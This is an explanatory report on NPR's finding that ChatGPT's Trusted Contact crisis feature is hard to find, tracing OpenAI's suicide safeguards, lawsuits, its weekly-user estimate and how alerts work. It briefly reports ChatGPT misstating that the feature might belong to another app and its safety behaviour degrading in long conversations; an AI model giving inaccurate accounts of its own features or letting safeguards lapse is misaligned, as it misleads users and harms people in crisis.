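# NPR's report that ChatGPT's Trusted Contact crisis feature is hard to find

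## How ChatGPT treated suicidal users before October 2025, and the first proposal of a trusted contact

In September 2026 the American public broadcaster NPR looked for a safety setting in ChatGPT and had trouble finding it. The setting, Trusted Contact, lets an adult name one person who may get a message if the user appears to be at serious risk of suicide. According to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), ChatGPT had never alerted the reporter or the reporter's editor to the setting. Their colleague created a new account and saw no mention of it, and when she asked about it, ChatGPT first answered that she might be thinking of another app.

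OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released Trusted Contact in May 2026, more than eight months after it first proposed the feature. ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot that OpenAI does not market as health care, but many people use chatbots that way. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, from August 2026, cites a survey in which 3 in 10 American adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

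### What ChatGPT did when a user mentioned suicide

In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT serious public-health questions on subjects including suicide, addiction and sexual assault. Only about 22% of the answers named a resource such as a helpline, according to KSL's *ChatGPT's responses to suicide, addiction, sexual assault crises raise questions*.

In *Helping people when they need it most*, a post of 26 August 2025, OpenAI said that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold instructions for self-harm and to shift into supportive language. When a user writes of wanting to hurt themselves, ChatGPT should acknowledge the feeling and then encourage them to seek help. It is also trained to refer users to crisis services. In the United States it gives 988, the number for calling or texting the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline since 2022. In Britain it names the Samaritans, and elsewhere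 it points to an online directory of helplines.

Training makes a good reply likely but doesn't guarantee one, so OpenAI also ran classifiers, separate programs that check the model's replies, and blocked those that went against the safety training. Protections were stronger for minors and logged-out users. OpenAI blocked images of self-harm for all users, and ChatGPT suggested taking a break during very long sessions.

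According to an OpenAI help page, the crisis lines ChatGPT refers users to are independent organisations. OpenAI does not monitor or join those conversations, and the lines' staff cannot open a caller's ChatGPT account. Callers probably prefer this separation, but it means that OpenAI cannot learn from a helpline whether a person who received its number called, and that the counsellor who answers does not know what the caller has told ChatGPT, even if they have been chatting with it for weeks.

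When OpenAI's systems detected a user planning to harm others, a small trained team reviewed the conversation. The team could ban the account or, if the threat was serious and imminent, contact the police. In its August post, OpenAI described no such review for adults who were a danger only to themselves.

In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges, and that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave the example of ChatGPT correctly offering a hotline number when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period giving an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also conceded that its classifiers had let through content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less severe than it was. It was still researching how to carry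 a warning over between chats, so that someone who disclosed suicidal intent in one would still get an appropriate reply in the next.

OpenAI did not disclose how often any of this happened or how long a conversation had to run before the training weakened. The only number it gave was that GPT-5, the default model since that month, produced over 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies than its predecessor GPT-4o. That is hard to interpret without a starting rate, and nearly three-quarters of the poor responses could have remained. People who are depressed for months and have a chatbot on their phone also tend to have long conversations, which is where OpenAI had just located the problem, but it did not say in the post whether the comparison covered them.

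On the day of OpenAI's post, a psychiatric journal published a study by the research institute RAND on how ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answer questions about suicide. The study found that all three needed "further refinement", Fortune (2025) reported.

### Sophie Rottenberg

NPR's August 2026 report is mostly about Sophie Rottenberg, a public health policy analyst who left a job in Washington in 2024, spent the summer travelling and climbed Kilimanjaro. That autumn she complained of sleeplessness and anxiety, and by Thanksgiving she was using the word depression. She moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York. Her father is a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself. Her parents helped her find a therapist and consulted doctors about her physical symptoms.

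She was also talking to ChatGPT, mostly about ordinary things such as recipes, cover letters and names for a puppy. But she had given it instructions, popular on Reddit, that made it play a therapist called Harry, and over the autumn and winter she repeatedly talked to Harry about her sleep, medication and mood. The chat log that her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, later gave to NPR runs to nearly 1,800 pages.

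When Rottenberg disclosed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT praised her courage and laid out six steps. It advised her to see a therapist, consider medication and make a safety plan, which is a short list, written in advance, of warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact in a crisis. Under "Emergency Contacts" it suggested writing down the numbers of trusted friends, relatives or a crisis line, and it gave her the number 988. On another occasion she wrote that she had a plan to end her life, and the chatbot urged her to reach out to someone right away, as Sy, Fecteau and Bloom reported for PBS in October 2025.

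So in these exchanges the software did roughly what OpenAI had trained it to do. Her parents, her closest friend and the therapist she was seeing in person did not know that she was suicidal. It is unclear whether she ever contacted 988. If she wrote a list of emergency contacts, only she could act on it.

Rottenberg died by suicide in early February 2025, at 29. (NPR's September report mistakenly puts her death in 2024. NPR's August report has the right date, and an October 2025 PBS broadcast also placed her death earlier that year.) Her family learned of the conversations only about six months after her death, when her best friend asked to look through her laptop, according to RNZ's *The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note*, an interview with Reiley on New Zealand's public radio.

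Reiley does not believe that ChatGPT caused her daughter's death, according to *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis*, NPR's radio version of the story (Chatterjee, 2026). But she thinks that if her daughter had not had Harry to confide in, more of the distress would have spilled over into her relationships with real people, and her daughter might be alive. She told Sy and colleagues that the chatbot also helped her daughter seem more put together than she was. No one can test what would have happened without the chatbot. Rottenberg was deeply ashamed of falling apart, by her mother's account, and might have told nobody at all.

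Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs the suicide prevention charity Now Matters Now, read the log for NPR and thought that the chatbot kept answering Rottenberg's requests without attending to her state of mind. She said a therapist who knew that Rottenberg was suicidal would have started with the suicidal thoughts and asked what had set them off that morning. Her main criticism was that the chatbot never tried to find out why Rottenberg would not tell her therapist. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, said that someone who intends to die needs a connection to a trained human being, and that a chatbot's suggestion to call one does not provide it. Rottenberg was using an older version of ChatGPT, and experts told Chatterjee that general-purpose chatbots have become much safer since. But that improvement is in the wording of the replies, which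 does not address Wilcox's complaint.

Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* pointed out in September 2025 that ChatGPT had not reported that Rottenberg was a danger to herself, as a human therapist would have had to. Rottenberg did have a human therapist, but a duty to report applies to what the patient discloses, and she had disclosed her suicidal thoughts to Harry instead. No such duty applied there, and OpenAI had built no way to pass those disclosures on.

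### The Raine lawsuit

On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who had died by suicide that April at 16, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They bring seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death (Raine and Raine, *Complaint*, 2025). They allege that ChatGPT gave their son harmful information and drew him "deeper into a dark and hopeless place" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They also allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

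OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing that November, its lawyers argued that Raine had shown serious risk factors for years before he used the chatbot, and that it had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (Claims Journal, 2025). The family's lawyer called the filing "disturbing" and accused the company of finding fault with everyone but itself. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI expressed sympathy for the family and objected that the complaint had used "selective portions" of the chats.

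These are the two sides' accounts, and the case was still before the San Francisco court in December 2026. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), it was by then one of 33 coordinated suits, and a central question in them was whether ChatGPT is a product, and so subject to product liability law, or a service, as OpenAI maintains.

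OpenAI cites the 100 referrals as evidence that its safeguards worked. Its lawyers also wrote that Raine had told ChatGPT he repeatedly reached out to people around him and was ignored. If both statements are true, ChatGPT kept recommending human contact to a boy who said that people had ignored his attempts to reach them, and it had no other way to respond.

### Two designs for a trusted contact

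OpenAI published its August post on the day the Raines sued. The post did not name them, but it referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" and explained that the company had meant to publish after its next major update. Towards the end, it described plans for one-click access to emergency services and perhaps a network of licensed therapists whom users could reach through ChatGPT. A short passage among these plans, on "trusted contacts", contained two rather different ideas.

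OpenAI said it was "exploring" a feature that would store a user's emergency contacts, such as friends or relatives, and let the user message or call one of them with a single click. ChatGPT would suggest wording to make the conversation easier to start. OpenAI was only "considering" a second feature, which would let people opt in to having ChatGPT itself reach out to a designated contact "in severe cases".

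The designs differ in who acts and when. With the shortcut, the suicidal person still has to decide to tell someone, at the time when that decision is hardest. The software helps with finding the number and thinking of a first sentence, which could be enough for someone who wants to talk but can't begin. It is hard to see how a button would help someone like Rottenberg, who was determined to keep the people around her from knowing, though they would have dropped everything for her.

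Outreach by ChatGPT lets the user decide to involve someone in advance, perhaps on a calmer day. Once the user has consented, ChatGPT can send a message without the user doing anything more. But a person or an automated system has to judge which conversations are severe, and will sometimes be wrong. A frightened friend might call about a line of fiction, or no one might call during a real crisis. Outreach is also opt-in, so it can protect only people who knew about it and turned it on beforehand. The August post doesn't explain how users would learn about it.

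Consent also answers OpenAI's objection to the more drastic alternative of calling the police. The company wrote that for the time being it did not pass self-harm cases to the police, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT "uniquely private" and wanted to respect that. It gave no other reason. The argument is presumably that people tell ChatGPT things because they expect them to go no further, and a user who feared a police visit might stop disclosing anything. But OpenAI was willing to break the same privacy when the threat was to somebody else. A trusted contact avoids much of the privacy problem because the user has agreed to the disclosure in advance and chosen who receives it.

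### The 120-day plan and the alerts to parents

A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI previewed its work for the next 120 days, through the end of December. Connections to trusted contacts were one of four areas of focus, along with help for people in other kinds of crisis, easier access to emergency services and experts, and protections for teenagers.

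Most of the detail concerned other measures. OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to its slower "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering and had followed safety rules more consistently in the company's tests. It had a council of outside experts on well-being and a network of more than 250 physicians to advise it. OpenAI added nothing to what it had written about trusted contacts in August and gave no date for introducing them. It described "a focused effort" to launch as many improvements as possible that year and warned that some would take longer. Trusted Contact appeared four months after the 120 days ended.

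OpenAI started with teenagers, releasing parental controls on 29 September that link a parent's account to that of a child aged 13 or over. According to OpenAI's *Memperkenalkan pengawasan orang tua* (2025), the Indonesian edition of the announcement, either the parent or the teenager can send an invitation, which the other must accept. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off its voice mode or memory, and decide whether the stricter content rules for teenagers stay on. The teenager can unlink the accounts, but the parent is notified.

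The controls also introduced the first alerts. Software looks for signs that a teenager on a linked account may be thinking of self-harm, and a small team of specially trained people reviews any it finds. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless they have opted out. The company admitted that it would sometimes send false alarms but argued that this was better than staying silent. It promised to share only the information that parents or emergency responders need to keep the teenager safe.

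In its post of 26 August, OpenAI had cited privacy as its reason for not referring any self-harm cases to the police. It was now working out when it should contact law enforcement or other emergency services about a teenager, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent. In July 2026 the company widened the alerts to cover more situations in which a teenager might need an adult urgently, including a ban from ChatGPT for violent activity.

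When OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, it described the feature as building on these parental alerts. With parental controls, someone other than the person at risk has a reason to look for the setting. A worried mother can read about it in the news, find the menu and send the invitation, and the teenager only has to accept, though Axios doubted that many 13- to 18-year-olds would agree to link their accounts. An adult has no one to send the invitation, which bears directly on NPR's later complaint that Trusted Contact is hard to find. Rottenberg's parents were watching her closely and would surely have accepted any role she offered them, but at 29 she was too old for parental controls, and in the autumn of 2025 ChatGPT still had no setting through which an adult could name a contact.

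## October 2025: where the figure of more than a million users comes from

NPR began its September 2026 report by saying that more than a million weekly users of ChatGPT discuss suicide and self-harm. It called this figure its own estimate from data OpenAI had released the previous autumn. The estimate is based on a single percentage in a post that was mainly about another subject.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post of 27 October, is mostly about how an update to GPT-5 had improved its replies to people in distress. OpenAI also estimated that in any one week about 0.15% of active users show "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent" in their chats, and that signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, whether explicit or implicit, appear in 0.05% of messages. The post doesn't say how many people this represents, so NPR and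 others multiplied 0.15% by the number of ChatGPT users.

### From a percentage to a million people

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and 0.15% of that is 1.2 million people a week, the total given in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In August 2026, NPR calculated 1.35 million from 900 million weekly users, the figure given that February in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the end of September, two weeks after NPR's second report, OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users, and 0.15% of that is 1.8 million.

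The last figure is less certain than the first, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the 2025 rate still held. The audience had grown by half in a year, and the newcomers may confide in a chatbot more or less readily than earlier users. OpenAI also updated ChatGPT to help it detect subtle cues and risk that builds up over time, according to the company's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026). If OpenAI used similar methods for a new count, it would probably find users it missed in 2025, and the rate could rise even if what people write stayed the same. The company had warned in October that future measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones". Researchers were still quoting the old percentage more than a year later, including Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*.

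The percentage for messages is only a third of the percentage for users, even though it includes implicit signs as well as explicit ones, because even people in severe distress mostly write to ChatGPT about other things, as Sophie Rottenberg did with her recipes and cover letters. Suppose that 1,000 people each send 20 messages in a week. On OpenAI's percentages, 10 of their 20,000 messages would contain some sign of suicidal thinking, and one or two of the 1,000 people would have a conversation with explicit signs of planning or intent. The two estimates are reasonably consistent, but the message figure can't be converted into a number of people because OpenAI did not report how many users wrote those messages.

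### What OpenAI counted and what NPR wrote

In August, NPR described the people counted in this figure as "expressing suicidal plans or intent", which is close to OpenAI's definition. In September, it described them as people who "discuss suicide and self-harm", a much larger group.

OpenAI's definition leaves out some people who discuss suicide or self-harm in the ordinary sense of the words, such as a student writing an essay on prevention, a father worried about his son, or a widow trying to understand her husband's death. It also leaves out people who injure themselves with no wish to die, and people who sometimes wish they would not wake up but have no plan to act on it. Users who only hint are left out too, because implicit signs count towards the percentage of messages but not the percentage of users. The figure of 1.2 million is therefore too low for NPR's September wording, possibly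 by a lot.

Both of NPR's versions drop the word "potential", which has the opposite effect. Explicit signs of potential intent can appear in a novelist's draft, a bleak joke or the chats of someone testing the safeguards. Such cases make the figure too high as a count of people who mean to end their lives, though it also leaves out people who have such plans and never type them.

The 1.2 million total covers one week. Some people appear in one week's total but not the next, so the number of different people over a year must be larger. It must also be far smaller than 52 times that total, because many people appear in more than one week. If OpenAI counts accounts, a person with two accounts could be counted twice.

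NPR's September sentence is probably true and an understatement. The main way this could be wrong is if the counting software flagged a great many people who had shown no sign of suicidal planning.

### Why a detector for rare events raises so many false alarms

Engineers judge a detector by its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are what it was looking for, and its recall, the share of all such conversations that it flags. A program that flagged every conversation on ChatGPT would have perfect recall but almost no precision, while one that flagged only the most explicit statements of intent would be right nearly every time but miss most of the people it was built to find.

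OpenAI wrote in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. It compared this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

A hypothetical example shows how wrong flags can outnumber correct ones at OpenAI's rate of 0.15%. Suppose that 1,500 of a million users have had a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that a detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It finds 1,350 people and misses 150, but it also flags 9,985 of the other 998,500 users. Only 12% of the 11,335 flagged users are flagged correctly. Someone who took the flags as a count would report a rate of 1.13%, more than seven times the true one. For half of the flags to be correct, the rate of wrong flags would have to fall from 1% to about 0.14%.

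A poor detector can still yield an accurate count if people check its work. They can read a random sample of the flagged conversations to estimate the precision, then multiply the number of flags by the precision and divide by the recall. In the example, this gives the original 1,500. Recall is harder to measure because the missed cases are scattered among everyone the software didn't flag. In the example, there are 150 missed cases among almost 989,000 people, so a reviewer would have to read the chats of about 6,600 users to find one. OpenAI may well have made a correction of this kind, but it gave neither its precision nor its recall in the post and did not say whether 0.15% is the raw share of flagged users or a corrected one.

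Real detectors can be more accurate than the invented one and still produce mostly false alarms. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) tested the software that monitors Sona, a mental health support chatbot, on conversations labelled by four clinical experts. The software flagged all 58 dialogues with active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged only 2 of the 309 with no warning sign. Those results are excellent, but the comparison left out borderline conversations, which are the most likely to confuse a detector. With the same error rates, checking the example's million users would produce about 6,500 false alarms alongside the 1,500 real cases, so four flags in five would be wrong. If one user in five were suicidal, about 97% of the same software's flags would be right, because real cases would be much more common.

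Even people who are correctly flagged are often not in immediate danger. During the Sona trial, a clinician received an alert whenever a participant reported suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire or disclosed them in a chat. Glasner and colleagues recorded 71 completed assessments after these alerts in the second phase. In 30 of them, the clinician found no suicidal risk using the standard screening questions. In 40, the participant reported recent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt but no current suicidal thoughts, and in one, the participant had current suicidal thoughts and a plan. Clinicians reached only 42% of the participants who had set off an alert, and those who never answered may have been better or worse off than those who did.

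### OpenAI's caveats and its test results

OpenAI described its estimate as an initial analysis. It said conversations of this kind were extremely rare and hard to detect, and warned that small differences in how it measures them could significantly affect the result. It added that the figures might "change materially" as its definitions and methods developed and its users' behaviour changed.

OpenAI also estimated in the post that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The second figure is the same as the one for suicide but is a separate estimate. Some users fall into more than one group, so the percentages can't be added together.

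In the post, OpenAI also reported that its clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when rating whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. This figure does not give a margin of error for the 0.15%, because the clinicians were not judging whether users were suicidal. OpenAI published no agreement rate for that judgement.

The agreement rate bears on OpenAI's claim that the replies had improved. Experienced clinicians disagreed about whether ChatGPT had answered well on about a quarter of the replies. Two people choosing at random between "desirable" and "undesirable" would agree half the time, so 71% to 77% is respectable but not high, and OpenAI itself called it "fair".

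In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in real use the updated GPT-5 gave replies that fell short of the company's rules on suicide and self-harm 65% less often than the version of 15 August. Clinicians who compared it with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers. In an automated test of more than 1,000 hard cases, 91% of the updated model's replies followed the rules, up from 77%. OpenAI had admitted in August that reliability in long conversations was a weakness, and in October it put that reliability at over 95%.

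OpenAI picked the test conversations because they were likely to make the model fail, and it stated that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The 9% error rate therefore can't be applied to the weekly total of 1.2 million people to estimate how many got a bad answer. For ordinary traffic, OpenAI published only the 65% improvement, again without the starting rate. It has since replaced these models, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

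### What other researchers have found

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's count because OpenAI holds the chats. The nearest thing to an independent check uses conversations that people agreed to make public. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection, looking for discussions of mental health in general. The share they found depended almost entirely on their definition. It was 0.21% when they counted only conversations in which a real, identifiable person explicitly sought help for a psychological problem, and 4.9%, about 23 times as high, when they counted any conversation that touched on mental health.

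Neither result confirms or refutes the 0.15% figure. McBain and colleagues counted conversations, while OpenAI counted users over a week, and one person may start dozens of conversations in that time. People who have agreed to share their chats are also likely to hold back their worst feelings. Human reviewers confirmed only 67% of the conversations the classifier flagged in a test sample, and mental health is a far more common subject than suicidal planning.

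The study is more useful for what it shows about definitions. If a change of wording can change a figure by a factor of 23, the difference between "planning or intent" and "discuss suicide and self-harm" is a concern. McBain and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes such figures separate conversations about a crisis, requests for clinical help, and general talk about feelings and relationships. NPR would have been less likely to mix up the groups if OpenAI had published its figures this way.

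An earlier analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to July 2025 found that 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection, according to *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*. That category is much broader than suicide.

Surveys make the use of chatbots for mental health look much more common than OpenAI's estimate does, mainly because they cover habits over weeks or years. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49, conducted in the same week that OpenAI published its estimate. Some 35% used AI tools for their mental health at least once in a typical week. About 18% had thought about suicide at least sometimes in the past year. After adjustment for other differences, their odds of being heavy users, who spend hours a week on such conversations, were 2.4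 times those of the other respondents. The respondents came from a commercial panel, so the percentages do not describe the country as a whole. The survey also covered the use of AI for mental health concerns in general, and someone with suicidal thoughts can talk to a chatbot every evening without mentioning them.

Another survey supports this. Gawel (2026) reported in November, in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI turn to it for help with their mental health, as do almost half of those in severe psychological distress.

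Very few researchers have asked people directly about taking suicidal thoughts to a chatbot. In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) wrote in August 2026 that the share of people who would do so was unknown. They asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety, who expected to be less likely to turn to a chatbot than to friends and family or to professionals. That is mildly reassuring, but the sample is tiny, and people's expectations don't reliably predict what they will do when they are alone at night.

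Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. Most were receiving professional care, and the most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden other people. Those who had thought about suicide in the past year reported relying on the chatbot more than the others did and getting more replies that made harm easier. Because everyone surveyed had used AI this way, the survey can't show how common the habit is. But it suggests that some of the people in OpenAI's total have a therapist and other people around them, as Rottenberg did.

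A rough comparison with survey data makes OpenAI's 0.15% estimate look believable. In 2022, about 5.2% of American adults, or 13.2 million people, reported serious thoughts of suicide in the past year, according to a government survey cited in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* If the same share held among 800 million ChatGPT users, about 42 million would have such thoughts each year. The 1.2 million users OpenAI estimates show ChatGPT explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week would be about 3% of that group. Applying the American rate is crude, because ChatGPT's users live all over the world and many are not adults.

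### How many of them could use Trusted Contact

The total is larger than the number of people Trusted Contact could help, because OpenAI offers the feature only to adults and excludes workplace accounts. The 0.15% is a share of all weekly users, and OpenAI has not broken it down by age or account type.

Teenagers could make up a noticeable part of that figure. A survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, found that 19.2% had ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice, or about 8.2 million young people. The rate was 24.1% among those aged 18 to 21 and, if the population is spread evenly over these ages, roughly 16% among those aged 12 to 17. The younger group is too young for Trusted Contact, though the parental controls may cover some of them. Of all the young people who had asked a chatbot, 63% had told nobody.

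Someone who uses ChatGPT through a workplace account may well write to it about a personal crisis, and would count towards the 0.15% if OpenAI included such accounts in its weekly users. People can also use ChatGPT without logging in, but then they have no settings where they can name a trusted contact.

The users counted in the weekly total are also the wrong group to start from, because people have to set up the feature in advance. The group changes from week to week, and neither OpenAI nor the users can know who will be in it next spring. Someone in danger this week might have had to name a friend months ago, when they would not have been in the 0.15%.

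## May 2026: how Trusted Contact works

On 27 February 2026, six months after first proposing Trusted Contact, OpenAI wrote in one sentence of a post that the feature would "soon" let adults choose someone to be notified when they might need additional support. In the same post, OpenAI reported that a court had combined a number of mental health lawsuits involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. The plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court that they intended to file more.

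OpenAI began releasing the feature on 7 May. It had described two designs in August 2025 and built the more ambitious one, in which OpenAI itself contacts a friend or relative. It also kept the other design's suggested wording for users who would rather make contact themselves. OpenAI consulted the American Psychological Association and its own network of physicians, which by then had more than 260 members in 60 countries. Arthur Evans, the association's chief executive, said in the launch post that identifying a trusted person in advance "can make it easier to reach out" when support matters most.

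### Naming a contact

Ruth, an invented user in her forties, lives alone and has a personal ChatGPT account. She has been depressed before but is currently well. She opens Settings, selects "Trusted contact" and then "Add contact", and enters her brother Colin's name and email address. OpenAI recommends adding a phone number, but only the email address is compulsory. She completes the form by ticking a consent box and saving, according to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*. Colin must be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea. Each account can have only one contact, so Ruth can't add a friend as a backup in case Colin is unreachable.

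OpenAI advises Ruth to talk to her brother Colin before she invites him and suggests ways to begin, such as explaining that she finds it hard to ask for help when she is struggling. The conversation is optional and probably the hardest part of the set-up. The form takes a minute or two, but to use the feature as intended, Ruth has to tell Colin on an ordinary day that she may one day be suicidal. If she doesn't, he learns it from an automated invitation, which he may find alarming or mistake for spam.

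The invitation can arrive by email, text message, WhatsApp or in the ChatGPT app. It explains the role and gives Colin his sister's name and email address. He doesn't need a ChatGPT account, according to OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact*. He selects "Accept", which makes Ruth an enrolled user. He has a week to do this, and until he does, nothing Ruth writes can lead to an alert. OpenAI already has Colin's name and email address, whether or not he accepts. It says it keeps them only as long as it needs them to run the feature, with exceptions for legal, security and abuse-prevention reasons.

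If Colin declines or the week runs out, ChatGPT prompts Ruth to choose someone else. It tells her only that he is unable to be her contact at this time, whether he refused, overlooked the email or is too young. That spares Colin some awkwardness. But according to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*, Ruth can't invite him again once he has actively declined. Colin might decline because the email puzzled him, and then be unable to accept after Ruth explains it that evening. If he had ignored the email instead, she could presumably have sent another.

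Either of them can end the arrangement later. Ruth can remove Colin in Settings at any time, and ChatGPT sends him a short message to let him know. If his phone number or other details change, she has to remove him, enter him again and wait for him to accept a new invitation. Until he accepts, she has no trusted contact. Colin has to write to OpenAI's support staff to leave, although OpenAI wrote in its launch post that contacts could remove themselves "at any time". The removal may take up to a week, so he could still receive an alert after asking to leave.

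### From a flagged conversation to an alert

Some months later, Ruth is doing badly. At half past eleven one night, automated monitoring flags a message she types as possible talk of suicide. ChatGPT points her to a crisis line, as it would for anyone. Because she is enrolled, it also warns her that OpenAI may notify her trusted contact, encourages her to get in touch with him herself, and suggests a few opening lines.

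Nobody at OpenAI has read the conversation yet. OpenAI promises in its main help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, that it will not send the conversation to human review or notify the contact about it unless the user has received this warning.

The warning gives Ruth a chance to contact Colin before OpenAI does, and her own message could tell him far more than OpenAI's would. She could also open Settings and remove him as her contact. OpenAI does not explain on its help pages whether an alert already under review would still go out after that, or whether she could tell the reviewers that they had misunderstood. Someone determined to keep others from knowing, as Sophie Rottenberg was, might use those minutes to switch the feature off. But if Ruth did this, Colin would be notified of his removal, and he might call her if he remembered what the feature was for.

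A small team of specially trained reviewers decides whether the conversation may indicate a serious safety concern. OpenAI says it tries to review these cases in under an hour, which is slow for somebody in acute danger, even if it is quick for a company with more than a billion users. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, points out that people can move towards a crisis and back again, sometimes within a single conversation. By the time a reviewer reads what Ruth wrote, she may be asleep, or in more danger than when she wrote it.

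The hour also covers only OpenAI's part. If the reviewers send the alert at twenty past twelve, Colin may not look at the phone beside his bed until seven. OpenAI doesn't mention sending a second alert, asking him to confirm that he has read the first, or trying another person. It advises users to choose someone they can usually reach, and warns them that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service and that they should not rely on it alone.

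The alert is brief. In its sample, OpenAI names the user and says it "recently detected a conversation" in which she discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern. OpenAI asks the contact to reach out to her, links to advice on how to do so, and tells him he is not responsible for keeping her safe. It also warns that its systems may have misread the conversation and that the conversation may not reflect how she feels now. If he is worried about her immediate safety, OpenAI advises him to call emergency services or a helpline.

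The alert doesn't quote the chat or include a transcript, so Colin doesn't learn whether Ruth described a plan, how long she has felt this way or what set it off. He can't tell whether to ring her after breakfast or drive over now, and he can find out only by asking her.

OpenAI advises contacts on how to approach that conversation. Colin should look for a private moment, start gently and then ask plainly whether she is thinking of ending her life, since research shows that asking does not increase suicidal thoughts. He should avoid judging her, making her feel guilty or telling her that things are not so bad. If he can't reach her, OpenAI suggests contacting her another way or asking another trusted person to check on her.

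Clinicians call it a "warm handoff" when a provider puts a patient directly in touch with the next source of care. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which this worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety, and they ask whether a chatbot can do it. Trusted Contact does part of this. It alerts Colin to the danger without Ruth having to make a call, whereas she would have to call a hotline herself. But he has no training, and he has less information about her evening than ChatGPT has.

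### Who is left out, and where OpenAI's descriptions differ

Ruth is eligible because she is an adult with a personal account. OpenAI excludes anyone under 18 and offers the parental alerts for them instead. It also excludes accounts in its shared workspaces (ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu), so an adult student whose only account comes from a university can't enrol. The feature is available in "most" countries and territories, but OpenAI does not list the exceptions on its main help page.

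The feature also did not cover voice conversations in September 2026, when OpenAI told NPR it was working on adding them. If Ruth had spoken to ChatGPT that night instead of typing, Colin would presumably not have been notified.

OpenAI's descriptions of what sets off an alert differ slightly. In the launch post, OpenAI wrote that users may be talking about "self-harm" and that the alert would state that self-harm had come up in a potentially concerning way. On the later help pages, including in the sample alert, it uses the word "suicide" instead. Saltz and Leibowicz treat self-injury without a wish to die as a distinct behaviour, although people who do it are at higher risk of suicide. A user who wrote about injuring herself without bringing up suicide could therefore set off an alert under the launch wording but not under the later wording.

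OpenAI has not explained the change on these pages. It may have narrowed the feature or only chosen a clearer word, since "suicide" will probably get a faster reaction from a contact than "self-harm" would. If the trigger is narrower, OpenAI may not notify a father whose adult daughter injures herself, even if she has named him as her contact.

Other discrepancies are minor. OpenAI mentions WhatsApp on the help pages but not in the launch post. It also says on one page that the invitation contains the user's email address, and on another that it contains an email address or phone number.

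### Safety summaries

Suppose Ruth writes on a Monday that she sees no point in going on, then on Thursday opens a new chat and asks a question that seems harmless without the context of the first chat. In August 2025, OpenAI was still researching how to carry a warning from one chat to the next. On 14 May 2026, a week after it launched Trusted Contact, OpenAI described a method for doing this, which it calls safety summaries.

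A safety summary is a short factual note about something in an earlier conversation that could matter in a rare, high-risk situation. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the note. OpenAI keeps it for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses it only when relevant to a serious safety concern. If ChatGPT has a note from Monday, it should answer Ruth's question on Thursday more carefully, perhaps by withholding details, calming the conversation or pointing her to help. The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI says the notes are not general long-term memory.

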